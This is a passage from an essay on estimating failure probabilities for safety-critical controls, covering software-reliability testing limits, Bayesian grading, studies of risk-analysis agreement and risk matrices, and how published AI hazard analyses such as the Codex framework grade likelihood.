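Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test the flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Ten thousand copies running side by side would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

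They also considered whether engineers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and projecting the improvement forward. They used data on six programs from an earlier experiment. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later one takes longer to find and removing it helps less. Littlewood and Strigini report the same pattern in tests of a command and control system, where total testing time rose almost twelvefold but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold.

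Another hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. The benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and Butler and Finelli object that no feasible test can confirm this. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would calculate a failure rate more than 300 times too low. The assumption had already failed at lower reliabilities in an experiment by John Knight and Leveson, which ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Joint failures were far more common than independence predicts.

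Butler and Finelli's argument has an exception that matters for control-based grades. If a system rarely receives inputs and each one is quick to test, centuries' worth of inputs can be tested in a short time. By their figures, a system that receives one input a day, tested at a tenth of a second per input, would need about 1.3 years of testing instead of a million. They set this case aside because such systems aren't usually real-time, but many protective controls, such as an emergency shutdown, act rarely. Testing can prove much more about these controls than about software that flies an aircraft continuously, provided that the simulated emergencies are realistic and quick to run.

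Littlewood and Strigini reach the same limit using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a prior, a set of beliefs about the failure rate, and updates it with evidence. An observer who begins with no useful beliefs and sees *t* hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will survive another *t* hours. That observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds of a billion more. An observer who has only a thousand hours of testing, but wants to end up believing the system will run for a million hours without a failure, essentially has to believe it from the start.

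A good development method gives only limited support for such a belief. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all *n* of its previous projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success on the next one at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short. A grade based on a control's type is limited in the same way, because it relies on the record of other controls of that type, and the new one may differ from them in some important way.

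Some engineers think nobody should attach probabilities to design faults. Littlewood and Strigini describe respected practitioners who think such numbers waste resources and encourage self-delusion, and others who cite the limits of testing to defend certifying software without numbers. They reply that these groups disagree about which practices make accidents rare enough, and that this is a question about probability. This is a good reply, but it shows only that people need to reason about probabilities, not that they can estimate them well. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes the resulting tension in IEC 61508, where one part highly recommends statistical testing for software at the strictest integrity level and another recognises that demonstrating very high reliability this way is very difficult.

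The lowest failure rate an assessor can demonstrate by testing depends on the system, the money available for testing, and the confidence the claim requires. The limit for a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system is very different from the limit for a national air traffic control network. Littlewood and Strigini reject the universal limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands that other writers have credited to them.

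### Starting from partial confidence

To claim more than the tests alone can show, an assessor needs another source of confidence, such as the simplicity of the design. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and few assessors can honestly supply one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial prior. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives two examples: 80 per cent confidence that a robot will have no catastrophic failure in a certain state, or 90 per cent confidence that the chance of one is below 1 in 1,000. Infinitely many complete priors fit either statement, and the assessor uses the worst result that any of them gives after the failure-free runs.

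An assessor might be 80 per cent confident that a control never fails, and then see it work on 1,000 demands in a row. The worst prior puts the other 20 per cent on a single failure probability of about 1 in 920. A control that poor would be dangerous, but it would still have about a one in three chance of working on all 1,000 demands. Combining these figures gives a chance of about 1 in 12,000 that the control fails on the next demand.

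| Starting confidence that the control never fails | Worst-case chance of failure after 1,000 clean demands |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in 3,600 |
| 80% | About 1 in 12,000 |
| 90% | About 1 in 25,000 |

By comparison, an assessor who started by treating every failure probability as equally likely would get about 1 in 1,000 from the same tests. (All of these are average chances of failure, not 95 per cent bounds, so they aren't comparable with the rule of three.)

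The result depends heavily on the starting confidence, so the assessor has to defend it. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 80 per cent would be reasonable after three similar controls had all turned out to be flawless. But it's hard to know that a control is flawless, for the same reasons that the new one is hard to test. If an engineer chooses 80 per cent only because they feel that sure, the figure is still an opinion, though it may look better supported.

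The method also can't supply a standard "safe" prior for every project. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, whether a prior is conservative depends on what the assessor has observed, which beliefs are justified, the statistical model and the claim. In the example, the worst prior for 1,000 clean demands puts the doubt at a failure rate near 1 in 920 demands. A control that poor would almost certainly have failed within 10,000 demands, so the worst prior for 10,000 clean demands would put the doubt at a lower failure rate.

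Recent work has also dropped the assumption that tests are independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how an assessor can state partial beliefs about the link between one test and the next and still calculate a conservative bound. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes cases in which a cautious assessor should eventually lose confidence as the failure-free run gets longer. If successes tend to follow successes, a very long run may reflect that tendency more than a low failure rate. An assessor should therefore vary the tests and restart the system between them, instead of just running more tests.

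### Revising the grade after an event

Once a grade has a number, an assessor can use it as a prior and update it as evidence arrives. A convenient form for a chance per demand is the beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It behaves roughly like a past record of *a* failures in *a* + *b* demands, so its average is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the control then fails *x* times in *n* new demands, the new average is:

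(*a* + *x*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

Suppose three assessors all put the chance of an event at 1 in 10,000 per demand, but with different degrees of confidence. The table shows what each should believe after another 1,000 demands.

| Prior | Equivalent past demands | Average at the start | After no events | After one event | After two events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 999.9) | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 5.5 in 10,000 | 10.5 in 10,000 |
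| Beta(1, 9999) | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.9 in 10,000 | 1.8 in 10,000 | 2.7 in 10,000 |
| Beta(10, 99990) | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.99 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 |

After one event, the assessor with the weakest prior should estimate a chance five times as high as the assessor with the strongest prior, although their grades were identical. The weakest prior mostly expresses a belief that the control is close to perfect, but it leaves about a 2 per cent chance that the control fails more often than 1 time in 1,000. A single event makes that high failure rate much more believable. Under Beta(1, 9999), the chance of such a high failure rate is only about 1 in 22,000, so the same event changes the estimate much less.

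A grade therefore needs a stated weight as well as a level. An assessor could write "Remote, about 1 in 10,000 per demand, with the weight of 1,000 demands". The assessor can choose the weight by estimating how many realistic demands would be as convincing as the evidence behind the grade. A grade based only on the type of a control should have little weight, since nobody has watched that control work. The grade should have much more weight if testers have put the control through 10,000 varied and realistic demands.

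The grade alone would hide the change, because 1.8 and 5.5 in 10,000 are both still Remote on the appendix's scale when the unit is a demand. The assessor with the weakest prior would move to Occasional after two events in the 1,000 demands, while the assessor with Beta(1, 9999) would need ten. For a Catastrophic hazard, moving from Remote to Occasional raises the risk from Serious to High, so a program that had overstated the strength of its evidence could keep a dangerous system in service for much longer without asking a more senior official.

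One event doesn't prove that a grade was wrong. If the true chance is 1 in 10,000 per demand, about one system in ten will have an event in its first 1,000 demands. An organisation with fifty such systems should expect a few early events even if all its grades are right, and should pool the results before revising the grades.

For very low probabilities, doubt about the analysis can matter more than the number it produces. Suppose a team calculates a failure rate of one in a billion hours and is 99 per cent sure that its analysis is sound. If the analysis is wrong, the rate might be one in 10,000 hours. The average is about one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1 per cent doubt. Such doubt is reasonable, since costly analyses that predict very rare accidents are often wrong, according to *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators'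 plight* (Strigini, 2025). The team would gain little from refining the calculation before reducing its doubt about the assumptions.

### When to regrade

At the U.S. Air Force test complex described earlier, staff review High risks every year and whenever somebody modifies the system. A yearly review is a useful backstop, but a grade can become wrong the day after one, so assessors should also regrade whenever a control fails a test, a near miss occurs, people start using the system differently, or a design assumption turns out to be false.

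A failed control test is the simplest case because the assessor can add it to the count. In the earlier reactor example, the relief valve had a failure probability of 1 in 100 and the reactor would burst once in 10,000 years. Suppose the valve's figure counts as one failure in 100 demands, and the valve then sticks in one of 20 tests. Its failure probability becomes 2 in 120, or 1 in 60, and the reactor would burst once in 6,000 years. The assessor should also find out why the valve stuck. If corrosion caused it and the plant's other valves are made of the same metal, the figures for those valves are wrong too.

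A near miss can reveal a link between controls that the assessor had assumed were independent. Suppose the reactor loses cooling once a year, and its control system and operator's alarm each fail one time in ten. If the two are independent, both should fail together about once in 100 years. If both fail in the plant's first two years and only the relief valve prevents an explosion, the chance of this was about 2 per cent under the original estimate, but would have been about 18 per cent if the two controls always failed together. The near miss is therefore much better evidence for a shared cause than for bad luck. It adds only one success to the relief valve's record, though managers may prefer to treat it as proof that the protection works.

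When a system's use changes, the assessor must remove past demands that no longer resemble the new ones. For example, the navigation software's record on Ariane 4 was poor evidence of how it would perform on Ariane 5. After such a change, a grade that had the weight of 10,000 demands might keep the weight of only a few hundred. More frequent use also raises the chance of an accident in a year, even if each use is the same as before.

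The standard requires programs to watch for these changes in a system's users, hardware, software and missions, and to tell the people who manage risk about them. It suggests including those people in the process that approves design changes. This would catch a new software version, but not a change that nobody submitted for approval, such as a crew starting to ignore an alarm.

An assessor may need to revise a grade before anything has gone wrong if a design assumption no longer holds. At Moerdijk, the plant's clean record after the catalyst changed was no reason to keep trusting the old tests, because the changed pellets had rarely, if ever, been exposed to the conditions that would make them react. An assessor can list in advance the assumptions behind each grade, how to check each one, and the grade that would apply if it were false. If an assumption fails its check, the worse grade should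 apply immediately, until new tests justify a better one.

A control should also be regraded after a repair, because the repair can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad software fix can do, and that apparently the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by it. Until then, the repaired control should have a weaker grade than it had before it failed.

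## How well control-based estimates have matched events

Even a careful assessor can produce grades that don't match what happens. The direct test would be to compare the grades with later events, but assessors use this method for events that have no record, so most of the evidence comes from related methods or from events that do have one.

Comparing control-based grades with events can test whether the grades rank events correctly and whether they are calibrated, meaning their probabilities are accurate. A method that made every probability a hundred times too low would still rank events correctly, but it would be no use for deciding whether a plant was safe enough.

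Many studies test neither and check only whether assessors agree with each other. *Issues in Benchmarking Human Reliability Analysis Methods* (Boring, Hendrickson and colleagues, 2008) uses essay marking to explain the difference between agreement and accuracy. Handwriting is known to affect marks, so two markers could agree on a wrong grade because both liked the writer's neat handwriting. Disagreement is more informative, because if two assessors give very different probabilities for one event, at least one of them is wrong.

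### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a large test of agreement between risk analysts. Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant, using the same documents and a single site visit. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurised tanks, and jointed arms for unloading ships and trucks.

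Six teams estimated how often each accident on a shared list would happen. The seventh instead counted the independent failures, or barriers, between normal operation and each accident. It put accidents that needed only one failure in the most likely of four levels, and rated those that needed more than three as highly improbable. This control-based grade is crude because it depends only on the number of protections, not on their type or how well they work.

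The six teams' first estimates differed widely. For a 10-inch pipe, the highest was 20,000 times the lowest. The teams had assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres, and one assumed the pipe was in use for 20 hours a year while others assumed it was always in use. They also used different failure data, or picked different numbers from the same source. The coordinators then gave all the teams the same pipe lengths, hours of use and number of deliveries, and the teams recalculated.

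The table covers the ten accidents that the seventh team graded. The medians and ratios are calculated from the teams' figures, and each ratio is the highest estimate divided by the lowest.

| Accident | Barriers | Median of the other teams, after recalculation | Ratio at first | Ratio after recalculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1 | Once in 390,000 years | 25,000 | 14,000 |
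| Truck tank ruptures | 1 to 2 | Once in 15 million years | 150 | 3,100 |
| 4-inch supply pipe breaks | 2 | Once in 270,000 years | 12 | 19 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 2 | Once in 650,000 years | 6,800 | 44 |
| 10-inch discharge pipe breaks | 2 | Once in 1 million years | 20,000 | 6 |
| 20-inch pipe from the refrigerated tank breaks | 2 | Once in 1.1 million years | 100 | 15 |
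| 8-inch feed pipe leaks badly | 3 | Once in 1.1 million years | 42 | 26 |
| Pressurised tank ruptures | 3 | Once in 1 million years | 26 | 33 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | More than 3 | Once in 2,100 years | 1,400 | 620 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | More than 3 | Once in 20 million years | 100 | 50 |

Shared assumptions removed most of the disagreement about three of the pipes (the 10-inch one, the 20-inch one and the 4-inch one from a pressurised tank), but much less or none of it for the other accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues write that the range fell to one or two orders of magnitude (factors of 10 to 100) for everything except the truck arm. Their figures don't quite support this, because the ratio for the ship arm was still above 600, and the ratio for the truck tank grew twentyfold after one team raised its estimate by a factor of more than 600.

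Differences this large would change who accepts the risk. The recalculated estimates for the ship arm range from once in 125 years to once in 77,000 years. Under the Department of Defense's suggested numbers, with a year as the unit, the first is Occasional and the second is Remote, so the risk of a fatal accident would be High for one team and Serious for another. The estimates for the truck arm range from Occasional to Improbable.

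Most of the spread in the truck arm estimates came from one team. It divided the accident into four causes: the arm breaking, the truck moving by accident, a defective flange, and a badly connected flange. Generic failure data existed only for the first cause, so the team had to guess how likely the other three were, and those guesses dominated its result. Lauridsen and colleagues call the estimate exceptionally pessimistic. It may be, but the teams didn't all include the same causes, and an estimate that leaves out causes because they lack data will be too low. The exercise had no accident record to show which team was closer.

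The six teams agreed much more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood. All of them rated the truck tank's rupture the least likely accident in the first round and the ship arm the most likely to fail after the recalculation. Some of this agreement may come from the teams' use of the same published failure data, which would give similar rankings even if the data were wrong for this plant.

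The barrier count produced a different order. The table contains 37 pairs of accidents with different counts, if the truck tank's "1 to 2" is treated as lying between one and two. The accident with fewer barriers had the higher median frequency, as expected, in 20 pairs and the lower one in 16, with one pair tied. This is only slightly better than chance. Counting the truck tank as a two-barrier accident improves the result only to 20 pairs against 12.

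Two accidents account for 14 of the 16 reversals. The ship arm had more than three barriers, yet the other teams' median frequency for it was over 100 times that of anything else in the table. The truck tank had only one or two, but such tanks rarely rupture and a truck is at the plant for only about 15 hours a year. A count of barriers leaves out how often each barrier fails and how often the danger arises. Lauridsen and colleagues also say that the number of barriers means little without a judgement of their quality.

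This test involves only one team and ten accidents, and it compares the barrier count with other estimates, which could also be wrong. Nor can it refute Leveson's ranks or the mitigation effectiveness scores, which take account of the type of control. But the effectiveness scores, like the barrier count, ignore how often a control is needed, so an alert scores 2 whether the crew needs it every day or once in ten years.

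Leveson cites the exercise as one of a few scientific evaluations of probabilistic risk analysis, all "with poor results". That criticism is fair for the absolute frequencies. But the exercise doesn't support her alternative either, because the only team whose ranking differed from the others' was the one that graded by protections instead of probabilities.

### What the teams meant by the same words

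The teams also disagreed about what they were grading. Some took a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that the tank vanished and released all its ammonia at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank would break and the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid. One team assumed the loss of 40 per cent of the roof. The teams' estimates of how far a dangerous concentration would spread ranged from 250 metres to almost five kilometres. They didn't share a meaning for "likely event" either, so if an assessor writes only "rupture: Remote", the reader has to guess what both words mean.

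Asking assessors how sure they are doesn't solve this. In an earlier European exercise on system reliability, which Lauridsen and colleagues mention, the error range each team gave for its own estimate was much narrower than the spread between the teams' estimates. An assessor working alone should therefore expect the real uncertainty to be greater than it feels.

Common rules can bring estimates closer together. *Benchmark risk analysis models*, a report on a Dutch exercise, compares five sets of software tools applied to an imaginary hazardous site. The results were largely within a factor of ten of each other. The report suggests that further improvement would be difficult unless the law required analysts to follow the standard Dutch handbooks. Such a law would make the results more consistent, which would help a regulator treat two factories alike, but every analyst would repeat any wrong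 failure rate in the handbooks.

### Finding the causes in the first place

A control-based grade depends on the list of scenarios, so it matters whether different analysts produce the same list. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* reports a test of STPA and two other methods that examine whole systems, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. The researchers used signal detection theory to score analysts on the risks they correctly identified, missed and wrongly reported. Analysts using STPA identified the most risks, but the reliability and validity of all three methods were weak to moderate, and the differences between them weren't statistically significant.

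A long list can therefore still miss important scenarios. The study tested how well people find risks and didn't examine likelihood grades.

Hospitals and car makers both use failure mode and effects analysis, but its results can depend on who does it. For *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two groups in the same British hospital trust analyse the use of two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Only about 17 per cent of the failures they listed appeared on both lists, and the groups' scores led to different priorities.

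In *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis Outputs: Are They Valid?* (2012), the same researchers compared the results with the trust's incident reports. The reports most often concerned doses that staff had failed to give. Neither group had listed omitted doses as a failure, so no rating scale could have helped them grade it. Incident reports are an imperfect check, since staff don't report everything and may notice a missed dose more easily than a slightly wrong one.

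### Predicting human error

Methods for estimating human error have been easier to check because people make mistakes often enough to count. In the 1990s, Barry Kirwan and colleagues tested three of these methods, THERP, HEART and JHEDI, on tasks with known error rates. Like SPAR-H, HEART starts with a basic error probability for a type of task and adjusts it for conditions such as time pressure.

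Aceves-Gonzalez, Caro-Rojas and colleagues (2024) summarise Kirwan's results in *Estimating the impact of label design on reducing the risk of medication errors*. Overall, the estimates correlated significantly with the known error rates, as did 23 of the individual sets. On average, 72 per cent of estimates (range 60 to 87 per cent) fell within a factor of ten of the known value, which Kirwan counted as precise.

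The correlation is good evidence that these methods can put tasks in roughly the right order. The precision figure is based on a loose standard. If people really make an error once in 100 attempts, any estimate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 counts as precise, and more than a quarter of the estimates were off by more than that factor of ten. An engineer who needs to know whether an operator fails on one demand in 50 or one in 500 can't rely on these estimates.

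Kirwan also had to choose tasks with known error rates so that he could check the estimates. The methods may do worse on tasks that nobody has performed, where assessors have less experience to draw on.

Aceves-Gonzalez and colleagues applied a version of HEART to a task without measured error rates. Eight experienced nurses in Colombia judged the risk of giving the wrong drug during an imagined shift in a neonatal intensive care unit, both with labels that looked alike and with labels redesigned to be easier to tell apart. The estimated chance of error was more than 40 per cent lower with the redesigned labels.

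Nobody counted real errors with either label, so the 40 per cent figure is a calculation from the nurses' opinions. It's plausible that clearer labels are safer, and the nurses' ranking is probably right. The starting probability was also open to dispute. The nurses chose a category for routine tasks that leave time to correct an error, although they said the imagined shift didn't leave that time. Some had suggested a category for complex tasks instead.

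Nuclear researchers have compared predictions with the behaviour of control-room crews. Lois, Dang and colleagues (2009) documented the pilot phase of an international study involving several teams of analysts. Boring and colleagues explain that the study was designed to compare the methods' predictions with each other and with the performance of crews in a simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Researchers could check the predicted error rates and whether the analysts had correctly foreseen what would make a task difficult.

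The second check is valuable for grading controls. Suppose analysts predict that a crew will struggle because an alarm is ambiguous, but the crew understands the alarm and runs out of time instead. The prediction of failure might be correct, but a project that relied on the analysts' explanation would spend money on the wrong improvement.

In a later American study, more than one team used each method, so the researchers could separate differences caused by a method from those caused by the people applying it, which wasn't possible in the international study. They used the comparison to identify parts of the methods that analysts are likely to apply differently. If two competent teams can get different answers from the same instructions, a report should name the assessors as well as the method.

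Simulator studies can't confirm very low error rates, however, because too few crews take part. If 12 crews perform a task and all succeed, the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of failure is still about 22 per cent. A small study can show that crews find one task much harder than another, or that a display confuses them, but not that an operator's chance of error is as low as 1 in 1,000.

### Do better controls come with fewer losses?

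Some industries have enough losses to check control ratings against them. Cyber insurers, for example, ask applicants which security measures they use and later learn which customers make claims. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the broker Marsh McLennan compared questionnaire answers with later incidents. The measure most strongly linked to fewer incidents was hardening, which means configuring computers so that attackers have fewer ways in.

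A ranking like this could help a company decide what to do first. But Marsh McLennan earns money from insurance and security advice, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its questionnaires predict losses. Companies also describe their own controls, and sometimes overstate them. And a company that hardens its computers probably runs the rest of its security well, so hardening might prevent fewer incidents at a company that doesn't.

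Financial auditing provides a similar test without an insurance seller. In the United States, many listed companies must disclose serious weaknesses in the controls over their accounts. *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud* (Donelson, Ege and McInnis, 2017) found that companies with such weaknesses were more likely to have a fraud revealed later. The link came mainly from weaknesses that affected the whole company rather than particular accounts.

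This supports using control quality to decide which companies to examine first. It doesn't mean that a company with weak controls will probably commit fraud, since revealed fraud is rare in both groups. The weaknesses might give dishonest managers an opportunity, or they might be a sign that managers care little about accurate accounts. In the second case, repairing the controls without changing the managers would prevent less fraud than the figures imply.

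Both examples concern events with plenty of history. They make it more plausible that weak controls go with more losses in a new field, but they can't show how large the difference would be.

### When the matrix reverses the order

Even good likelihood grades can lead to bad decisions once an assessor enters them in a risk matrix. Leveson cites a 2008 paper by the risk analyst Anthony Cox, who showed that matrices can do worse than chance when the more severe hazards occur less often.

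A risk matrix can give a higher rating to the hazard with the lower expected harm. Suppose probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and each counts as high above 0.5. The matrix rates a hazard High if both are high, Medium if one is, and Low if neither is. A hazard with a probability of 0.6 and a severity of 0.15 is rated Medium, and its expected harm is 0.6 × 0.15, or 0.09. A hazard with a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35 is rated Low, although its expected harm is 0.14, more than 50 per cent higher.

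In both cases, probability and severity add up to 0.75. If that is true of every hazard on a list, every hazard rated Medium is a smaller risk than every hazard rated Low. A manager who used the matrix to choose between a Medium and a Low hazard would then pick the smaller risk every time, and would do better by tossing a coin, which would be right half the time.

The Department of Defense's matrix is less extreme. Given the probabilities in its appendix and its financial limits for severity, the expected loss is always at least $10,000 for a High risk and always under $1,000 for a Low risk. But the two classes in between, Serious and Medium, can be badly out of order. A 2 in a million chance of losing $10 million is Remote and Catastrophic, so it is a Serious risk, but the expected loss is only $20. A 9 in 10,000 chance of losing $9 million is Remote and Critical, so it is only a Medium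 risk, but the expected loss is $8,100, about 400 times as much.

Most of the reversal comes from the width of the Remote row. An organisation may reasonably worry more about one huge loss than about several smaller ones with the same total, which could justify some difference in the ratings, but these two losses are almost the same size.

Grading likelihood by control strength doesn't remove Cox's problem and could make it more common. Engineers usually put the strongest controls on the most dangerous hazards, so severe hazards tend to get low likelihood grades and minor hazards high ones. A matrix is most likely to mislead when grades follow this pattern, so a team should compare hazards near a colour boundary individually instead of relying on the matrix's colours.

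### Evidence from the helicopter and the naval vessel

Leveson's own evidence comes from projects where her team compared STPA with the official assessment. In the Black Hawk project, the STPA analysts found scenarios she considers realistic and relatively likely for every failure that the official assessment had dismissed as improbable. She also objects that the official assessors graded failures one at a time. A crew might cope with losing altitude information, losing heading information, or flying in poor visibility, but not with all three together.

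The naval vessel described earlier is Leveson's most striking case because the ship hit a submarine after the project had ignored an STPA analysis. She adds that the chance of a loss can depend heavily on conditions outside the ship when something fails, which risk matrices don't usually account for.

These anecdotes from STPA's developer are good reasons to doubt the official assessments, but weak evidence for control-based grades. STPA can produce a very long list of scenarios, and a long enough list will contain something that resembles almost any collision. A fair test would need the whole list, a grade for each scenario written down before the ships sailed, and a count of how often each scenario occurred across many ships.

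### Ordering has some support, absolute probability very little

Leveson wrote in 2019 that she knew of no scientific evaluation of the risk matrix's accuracy. Gregorian and Yoo didn't provide one for their STPA-informed version two years later. They applied it to a hypothetical future helicopter, which had no accidents to compare with the grades. Their thesis therefore shows that people can fill in the matrix, but not that causes scored 2 lead to more accidents than causes scored 5.

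The case for using control-based grades to rank scenarios is indirect but reasonable. Estimates of human error tracked known error rates, and companies with weak financial controls had more revealed frauds. The ammonia plant example shows that simply counting protections can produce the wrong order, so the grade has to reflect how well each control works and how often people need it. In the best result for absolute probabilities in these studies, about three-quarters of estimates were within a factor of ten, on tasks that already had a record. None of the studies reports a comparable result for probabilities based only on a control's type.

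Testing whether controls with higher scores fail less often would take fairly few drills. A team could put a group of high-scoring controls and a group of low-scoring controls through 100 realistic drills each. If the high-scoring controls fail one time in 100 and the low-scoring ones one time in ten, the team should see about one failure in the first group and ten in the second. The chance that the high-scoring group would do as badly as the low-scoring one is well under 1 per cent. Confirming that the high-scoring controls fail no more than one time in 100 would take about 300 drills without a failure.

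## How likelihood is graded for AI systems today

Several published methods for AI take their likelihood grades from the industries described so far. They differ in how a safeguard affects the grade and in what evidence they require for it.

### The Codex table

OpenAI's hazard analysis of Codex, a language model that writes computer code, borrowed directly from the Department of Defense's standard. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* that such systems were too new for quantitative data to be available in every case. They therefore used the standard's verbal likelihood levels, from Frequent (A) to Improbable (E), and based their estimates on tests of what Codex could do. They kept four severity categories, from Catastrophic (1) to Minor (4), but added harms such as discrimination and radicalisation.

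Each pairing of number and letter leads to a decision.

| Decision | Pairings |
|---|---|
| Unacceptable: stop operations and fix the problem immediately | 1A, 1B, 1C, 2A, 2B, 3A |
| Undesirable: upper management accepts or rejects the risk | 1D, 2C, 2D, 3B, 3C |
| Acceptable after management review | 1E, 2E, 3D, 3E, 4A, 4B |
| Acceptable without review | 4C, 4D, 4E |

The paper illustrates the method with three hazards.

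| Hazard | Grade before controls | Controls | Grade after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps hostile groups build dangerous systems, such as weapons | 1E | Limits on the rate of use and on generating helper functions | 3E |
| Codex writes biased code that harms some groups of people | 2B | Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation, curated training data | 2C |
| Codex adds more bugs to code that already contains one | 2B | Code-checking tools, training the model to avoid malicious suggestions, documentation | 2C |

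For the biased code and the added bugs, the controls lower the likelihood by one level, from Probable to Occasional. This changes the decision from stopping operations to letting upper management choose. But the table gives no reason for lowering the likelihood by one level rather than none or two. It doesn't show which control accounts for the change, how often each one fails, or whether several could miss the same bug. It lists ways to verify the controls, such as red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), but gives no results.

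The table also gives no unit for likelihood. If Codex added a dangerous bug to one completion in 10,000, a programmer might go months without seeing one, while a service that produced a million completions a day would add 100 bugs daily. "Occasional" could describe how often the programmer sees a bug, but not how often the service produces one.

Gregorian and Yoo's scoring would give a very different grade for the same controls. Training the model to avoid malicious suggestions is a design change (3), the code-checking tools are detection (2), and the documentation is a procedure (1). The total of 6 is graded Improbable, so the hazard would become 2E and managers could accept it after a review. Neither method has measurements to show which grade is more accurate.

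Khlaaf and colleagues present the table as a simplified sample and acknowledge that how much each control lowers the risk is "still an open question". They are confident, though, that the controls will reduce even the highest risks, which is easier to defend than a claim that a control lowers risk by exactly one level.

The weapons hazard starts at Improbable for a different reason: Codex seemed incapable of the work. In tests, it handled two or three related variables but struggled with four or more. It never correctly wrote programs in which several processes run at once and have to coordinate, and it couldn't design software that spans many modules.

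The controls then change the severity of this hazard from 1 to 3 and leave the likelihood at E. This is hard to justify, because limiting the rate of use might slow down a weapon's designers but wouldn't make the finished weapon less deadly. The severity may have been changed instead of the likelihood because the scale has no level below E. The controls also make no difference to the decision, since 1E and 3E both require a management review.

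A likelihood grade based on a model's inability holds only until a more capable model arrives, so Khlaaf and colleagues recommend testing the model throughout its life. Even for the current model, failing a test is weak evidence of inability. They report that whether Codex's answer was correct often depended on a single word in the prompt, so a persistent user might succeed where the testers had failed.

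### Why rigour says less about a trained model

A year later, at the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) again recommended building on the Department of Defense's standard, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She places the likelihood of a hazard "beyond the scope of this paper" and calls estimating failure probabilities for AI systems an open problem. Her assessment template has one hazard entered, a skin-cancer classifier that misses cancers on non-white skin. She grades it 2B but lists no mitigations and no grade after mitigation.

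Khlaaf explains that the designers of a machine-learning model decide how it learns but not what it learns. In an ordinary program, an engineer can read the lines that shut down a reactor, and can sometimes prove mathematically that they meet the specification. Most of a neural network's behaviour comes from training, so there are no such lines to read. Khlaaf writes that many techniques that give engineers confidence in software, including formal proof and comprehensive testing, don't transfer to these models. Rigorous development is therefore even weaker evidence about a trained model than about ordinary code.

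Khlaaf says that rigorous techniques still matter for the software around the model, and cites research in which an ordinary coding error caused a vehicle to accelerate uncontrollably. An assessor can therefore apply the usual methods to an access check or a shutdown switch, even if nobody can apply them to the model itself.

Khlaaf's main proposal is to define an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system is designed to work. The idea comes from self-driving cars. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. She argues that assessors can't evaluate a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, so they should assess each intended use separately.

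Defining the system's use would make a likelihood grade more meaningful, because a model's chance of recommending a fatal drug dose is very different in a hospital and in a games studio. Testers would also know which situations to sample. But people use general-purpose assistants for whatever they like. If the assessor assumes that nobody will ask for medical advice, a control has to stop people from asking, and the assessor has to grade that control too.

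### A probability for each step

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, offer a much fuller procedure, based on methods from nuclear power and aerospace. They work at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and have turned the procedure into a spreadsheet. Assessors using it go through these steps:

1. They record the system's details, the period that the assessment covers (such as one year), and their assumptions, including any safeguards that exist or that they expect to exist.
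2. They work through a list of the system's capabilities, areas of knowledge, connections to the outside world and possible effects on society, and write scenarios in which each could lead to harm.
3. They break each scenario into a chain of steps from the first cause to the final harm.
4. They choose one of six severity levels. The lowest starts at one death or $10 million in damage, and the highest at 500 million deaths.
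5. They estimate the chance of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, and combine these chances to find a likelihood level.
6. They write down their evidence and reasoning. If members of a team disagree widely, they compare their assumptions, revise their estimates, and use the highest that remains.

In the paper's simplest example, the chance of a harmful scenario is:

P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

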